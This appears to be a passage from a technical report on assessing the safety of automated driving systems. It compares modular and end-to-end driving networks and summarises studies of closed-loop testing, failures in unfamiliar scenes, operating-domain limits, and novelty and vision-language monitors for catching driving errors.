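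Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can control it. Because the driver remains responsible, the group put this hazard in the lowest category, which requires only ordinary quality management. But when they applied ISO 21448, they found that it could cause severe injuries, so the developers would have to evaluate the remaining risk. For their example, the group assumed that this risk was too high and added a requirement to confirm the domain with several kinds of sensing.

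This is an illustration rather than a test, and the group works for the chip company Qualcomm. It is still useful to assessors because it shows how a developer can rate a domain detector as unimportant by assuming that the driver will correct its mistakes. The shuttle's makers cannot use that argument.

### Questions for a developer

SMIRK's weak points were visible only because its developers published detailed results. An assessor of a commercial system usually has to ask for such results. Asking the following questions would have uncovered most of the problems described here.

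About the object detector:

- Which hazard does each limit on errors come from, and what happens to people if the detector only just meets it?
- How many separate people, places and objects are in the final test, and what is the miss rate for the group with the worst result?
- How often does the detector mistake something else for a pedestrian, counted only over images that contain such an object?
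- Who ran the final test, and did they have any part in building the system?

About the novelty detector:

- Does an alarm make the vehicle brake, or prevent it from braking?
- Which correct detections does it reject, and whom do they show?
- Did the threshold still work on kinds of object that played no part in choosing it?
- At what distances or speeds is it switched off, and what takes its place there?

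About the domain detector:

- Which sensor or data source reveals that each condition of the domain no longer holds?
- If nothing detects a condition, what keeps the vehicle from driving outside it?
- How early does the alarm sound when conditions worsen slowly, and how did you measure this near the limit?
- Which results for the other two parts become invalid once the vehicle is outside its domain?

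About the system as a whole:

- Does every limit in the test report match the written requirement?
- Does a test count as passed when the vehicle responds, or only when it avoids the harm?
- Which tests do you repeat after retraining one of the networks?
- What would you have to observe in service to withdraw the safety case, and who has the authority to stop the vehicles?

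## Applying the division to networks that drive end to end

SMIRK's developers could count missed pedestrians because YOLOv5s returned its boxes before the rest of the system acted on them. In many newer driving systems, one neural network takes in the camera images, usually with the car's speed and route, and outputs the path the car should follow for the next few seconds. It doesn't pass a list of boxes to a planner. Engineers call this end-to-end driving, and companies disagree about how many separate parts such a network still needs around it.

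### From camera images to a path

The shuttle's makers train their object detector on labelled boxes and build the planner separately. An end-to-end network learns mostly from recordings of human driving. If p_k is the k-th of K points on the planned path, and q_k is where the human driver was at that moment, a simple loss is the average distance between them:

loss = (1/K) Σ ‖p_k − q_k‖

Training adjusts every layer, including the first image filters, to reduce this loss. The layers therefore keep whatever information improves the path, whether or not a bounding box could represent it. But this loss doesn't penalise the network for overlooking a pedestrian whom the human driver didn't need to avoid.

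Most developers add outputs besides the path. TransFuser++, one of the research networks that Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz tested in *Fail2Drive* (2026), combines camera and lidar data to plan a path and draw boxes around objects. Other networks predict lanes or occupancy grids. Vision-language-action models, which developers build on vision-language models, can also write a reason for the chosen path. These outputs help developers train the network and investigate its mistakes. But the path usually comes from the network's internal features rather than from these outputs, so a correct box does not guarantee that the car will avoid the object.

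### How four companies arrange it

Most of what outsiders know about commercial systems comes from the companies that sell them.

Waymo trains its main model end to end. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model's components exchange learned features, but the model also explicitly lists objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, this component can prompt the car to turn around.

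A separate validation layer on board then checks every proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer also uses AI and checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in the 2025 account the main model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss a pedestrian whom the main model has missed. Neither post gives an error rate for the layer.

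In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end network for the main driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" for redundancy and guardrails. On its product page, NVIDIA describes the second system as a safety-certified stack for perception and planning. The two systems will sometimes disagree, so the car also needs a rule for which one to follow.

The British company Wayve trains a single large network for the whole driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In a slide presentation for Wayve, Fabris claims that the system needs no high-definition maps and can work with different sensors. A funding announcement carried by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, refers to Wayve's "safety-by-design architecture", but the phrase doesn't identify any particular check. In *Wayve's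 Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an outside engineer, describes moving from scepticism to "cautious optimism" after a morning in one of Wayve's development cars. A morning's driving can show that a system handles ordinary traffic, but not how often it fails in rare situations.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk quoted by Understanding AI that the company once used separate modules because they were easier to debug. Tesla has since replaced them with an end-to-end network, which processes images from several cameras directly, according to KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025). Tesla's cars also have a system that checks camera visibility, and NHTSA is investigating that system.

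### The case for a single network

Elluswamy's first reason, quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, is that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. An example is how far a car should cross the centre line to give a cyclist room when another car is approaching. He also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". The shuttle's detector describes the man at the kerb by a box, the class "pedestrian" and a score, which leaves out that he is looking at his phone. The makers could add a field for gaze, but they would have to think of every useful cue in advance. An end-to-end network can learn to keep such cues, because errors in the path are used in training to adjust the layers that process the image.

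Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, also makes a commercial argument for a single general model in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He says that building a separate network for every application would overload the company, while a general model spreads the cost and adapts quickly to each customer.

Supporters also expect a large network trained on enough driving to handle rare scenes directly. It would not need a class for overturned trailers if it had learned that drivers go around anything large in the road. It is unclear how much driving is enough. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts safety-critical interactions at less than 0.03 per cent of driving time. At that rate, 1,700 hours of ordinary driving would contain up to about half an hour of them, and a million hours up to 300 hours.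 A company with a large fleet therefore has a much better chance of testing this idea than a university.

Waymo accepts part of this argument. It has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determines what is relevant. The remaining dispute is whether something outside the network should check its path.

### Why a network cannot vouch for itself

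Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". He said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot undo a mistake by reloading. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing. Waymo has not published the results behind Thirumalai's claim in either of its posts.

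The argument for an outside check does not depend on Waymo's results. If an end-to-end network misses the trailer, it may plan a path straight through it. Its boxes and its written explanation come from the same features, so they may leave out the trailer too. All the outputs would then agree even though the trailer was in the way, so their agreement is not evidence that the road is clear.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 34 billion adjustable weights, produces a path, a written chain of reasons, a short decision such as "yield" or "stop", and boxes around the objects it refers to. NVIDIA suggests that software could check these outputs against each other, by flagging missing boxes or testing whether the path matches the stated decision. This would catch contradictions, such as a path that speeds up when the decision is "stop", but not a mistake that is consistent across the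 outputs.

A milder form of the same objection applies to Waymo's own system. Waymo uses an AI critic to find bad driving on the road and in simulation, and warns that without one the driving system risks "grading its own homework". But its 2025 post describes the driver and the critic as versions of one foundation model. Adapting them to different tasks makes them partly independent, though they could still miss the same things.

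### Testing the path instead of the boxes

When no detector determines what the planner receives, the main output to test is the path. An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recording, then moves on to the next recorded image regardless of what the network planned. A closed-loop test moves a simulated car along the planned path and generates the next image from the car's new position.

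Judging a network's short plans and having it drive in closed loop can give very different results. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released end-to-end models on 269 turns in three simulators built from recordings of real roads. Four of the models also had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that judges short plans made at or near recorded positions. Their plans succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same four models passed only 9 to 68 per cent of the simulated turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drivers passed 88 to 100 per cent.

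Small errors in the car's direction explained many of the failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made each of three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it had otherwise passed. A monitor that checked the car on its approach would have had little to detect, because successful and failed attempts looked alike until the car entered the junction.

One of the six, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, passed 66 per cent of the turns in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator, but 28 and 42 per cent in the other two simulators. NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13 for the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for a version of Alpamayo 1.5. The ranges overlap, and the earlier model's lower pass rates outside AlpaSim are a good reason to test the new one in other simulators before drawing conclusions about real roads.

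The same experiments offer some support for end-to-end training. Gao and colleagues retrained 5 per cent of the weights in an open-source lane-keeping network, partly on situations the network had driven itself into. Its pass rate in AlpaSim rose from 19 to 76 per cent, and it also improved in the two simulators not used for training. The retrained model is their own, but the result suggests that better training data can fix some failures without adding a component.

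### Driving through unfamiliar scenes

Gerstenecker and colleagues designed 100 pairs of short routes in the simulator CARLA to measure how well driving models perform in unfamiliar situations. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something absent from the standard CARLA scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. They tested seven learned models, including three that members of the group had helped to develop. On average, the success rate was 22.8 per cent lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones.

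The models coped fairly well with harmless distractions, and often slowed for animals that resembled people in shape. They did worst when they had to do something unusual, such as stop and wait at a blocked road. In one scene, TransFuser++ drew a correct box around the vehicle blocking its way and still planned to drive at full speed. In another scenario, where cars were parked at odd angles, TransFuser++ sometimes avoided them despite getting their orientation wrong. Judging its driving by the accuracy of its boxes would have given the wrong result in both cases.

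Four of the models had nearly perfect scores on the ordinary version of one set of routes, but scored zero when a wall blocked the road, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it. TransFuser++ was one of the four, even though it had lidar. A separate check that only detects whether anything solid is within the stopping distance could have stopped the car, provided it read the lidar data directly.

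When pedestrians walked along its lane, SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, collided in 87 per cent of runs, and its text explanations often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. Software that compared the explanations with the path might have found no contradiction, since slowing down to follow a cyclist is reasonable.

But separating perception from planning would not have solved the problem either. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, which is equivalent to having a perfect object detector. Its success rate still fell from 85 to 58 per cent on the unfamiliar routes. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to zero. A rule-based planner did only slightly worse on the unfamiliar routes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues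 had extended its rules to cover these scenarios, so its result shows that the routes are solvable without showing that rules handle surprises better.

All these tests were run in simulation, and none included the complete commercial systems of Waymo, Tesla, Wayve or NVIDIA. They are good evidence that current research models can fail in unfamiliar scenes with no sign of trouble in their other outputs, but they can't show how often robotaxis fail this way.

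### Where to read a novelty score

An end-to-end network has the same kinds of signals as an object detector: its input, its internal features and its output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared these signals for VAD, an end-to-end planner, on 5,119 moments from nuScenes. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. By this standard, 31.4 per cent of the plans failed.

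| What the monitor reads | How it scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the front-camera image | Novelty | 0.500 |
| Features of the bird's-eye view | Novelty | 0.526 |
| Car's motion and route command | Trained on past failures | 0.753 |
| Features used for planning | Trained on past failures | 0.844 |
| Motion, command and planned path | Trained on past failures | 0.900 |
| All of these plus the planning features | Trained on past failures | 0.890 |

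The two novelty scores predicted ordinary planning errors hardly better than guessing. Guérin and colleagues found something similar for image classifiers, and this result has a similar limit. The test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so few of them can have been very unfamiliar. The result therefore leaves open whether the scores would have flagged an overturned trailer.

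The best monitor needed no access to the network's internal features, so an outside assessor could build one like it from the car's motion, route command and planned path. However, part of its success came from distinguishing turns from straight roads, which are easier. It was also much weaker at predicting a more direct measure of danger, whether a plan would pass within 1 metre of another road user. Its AUROC on that task was only 0.70, and a monitor that used the planning features did no better.

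Rejecting the 20 per cent of plans that this monitor rated riskiest would lower the failure rate among the rest to 17.1 per cent, but it would also leave the car without a path a fifth of the time. The planner is part of the network whose output is in doubt, so the car needs another way to drive to a stop. NVIDIA's second stack could provide one, as could a much simpler program that brakes while staying in the lane.

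Some researchers try to adapt the network to damaged images instead of raising an alarm. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), adaptation improved the driving scores of five models on ten simulated routes with severe camera noise. Where several configurations were tried for a model, the paper reports the best one, so a developer should expect smaller gains. In the open-loop tests, adaptation made results worse on some scenes, so the car would still need a monitor.

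### The operating domain still applies

Replacing the shuttle's detector and planner with one network would not change its permit. If the permit and the safety case cover only daylight, the shuttle must stay off the road at night, even if the new network drives well in the dark.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports an open-loop test of a driving model in which moderate artificial darkness left the collision rate unchanged at 0.14 per cent. In the darkest setting, the rate rose to 0.46 per cent and the average path error more than doubled, from 0.39 to 0.91 metres. A manufacturer that saw only the moderate result might conclude that the limit on light was unnecessary. It would need to test at every light level, in closed loop and with real night images, before asking for a wider permit.

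The domain detector is also the part that changes least, because the clock, the map and the rain sensor don't depend on how the shuttle plans its path. A company that claims a wider domain has fewer limits to check but more conditions to test. Fabris claims that Wayve's system can drive "day, night, and all weather" on motorways and in cities, but this refers to hands-off driving, where a driver can take over. Without that driver, Wayve would have to establish which weather the system can't handle, since even a Level 5 car may stop in a white-out.

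### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model can check conditions that have no dedicated sensor, such as a missing lane marking. Engineers can add a condition by describing it in words, without training a new network. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 232 concepts, from road signs to weather, with ten images of each. Prompts that defined each concept and divided the work among "experts" on subjects like signs and weather gave the best results.

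Each image in this dataset has only one label, so the test measured how often a model found the labelled condition but not how often it raised a false alarm. Ten images are also very few, so even a model that recognised fog in all ten could have a miss rate as high as about a quarter (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). Most images show daytime scenes, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models detect dusk.

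These models may also need training for the task. In *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), a model was close to useless at recognising safety-critical driving events until it was trained on them. But training it only on multiple-choice questions made it worse at following open-ended instructions, the flexibility that makes such models attractive as monitors.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to evaluate the driving instead of the scene. The model is given a clip that ends 2.5 seconds early and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. If a car brakes for a stop sign printed on a billboard, the monitor should report an error. The prediction is closer to independent evidence than the driving network's own explanation,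 because it comes from a separate model without access to the outcome.

On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77.3 per cent of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12.0 per cent of the correct ones. A version that saw the whole clip and judged it in one step caught 53.6 per cent and raised false alarms on 7.2 per cent. The group had chosen the model and settings using some clips of the same kind, so scores on new footage would probably be lower.

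In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which is the more serious error. It also treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so it can't report a car that kept its speed when it should have slowed.

It is also far too slow to brake a car. The same variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, during which the shuttle would travel about 390 metres. Waymo also considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and uses them for hints about the scene.

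The shuttle's operator could still run such a monitor overnight on the day's recordings. But if one clip in a thousand showed a wrong action, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.
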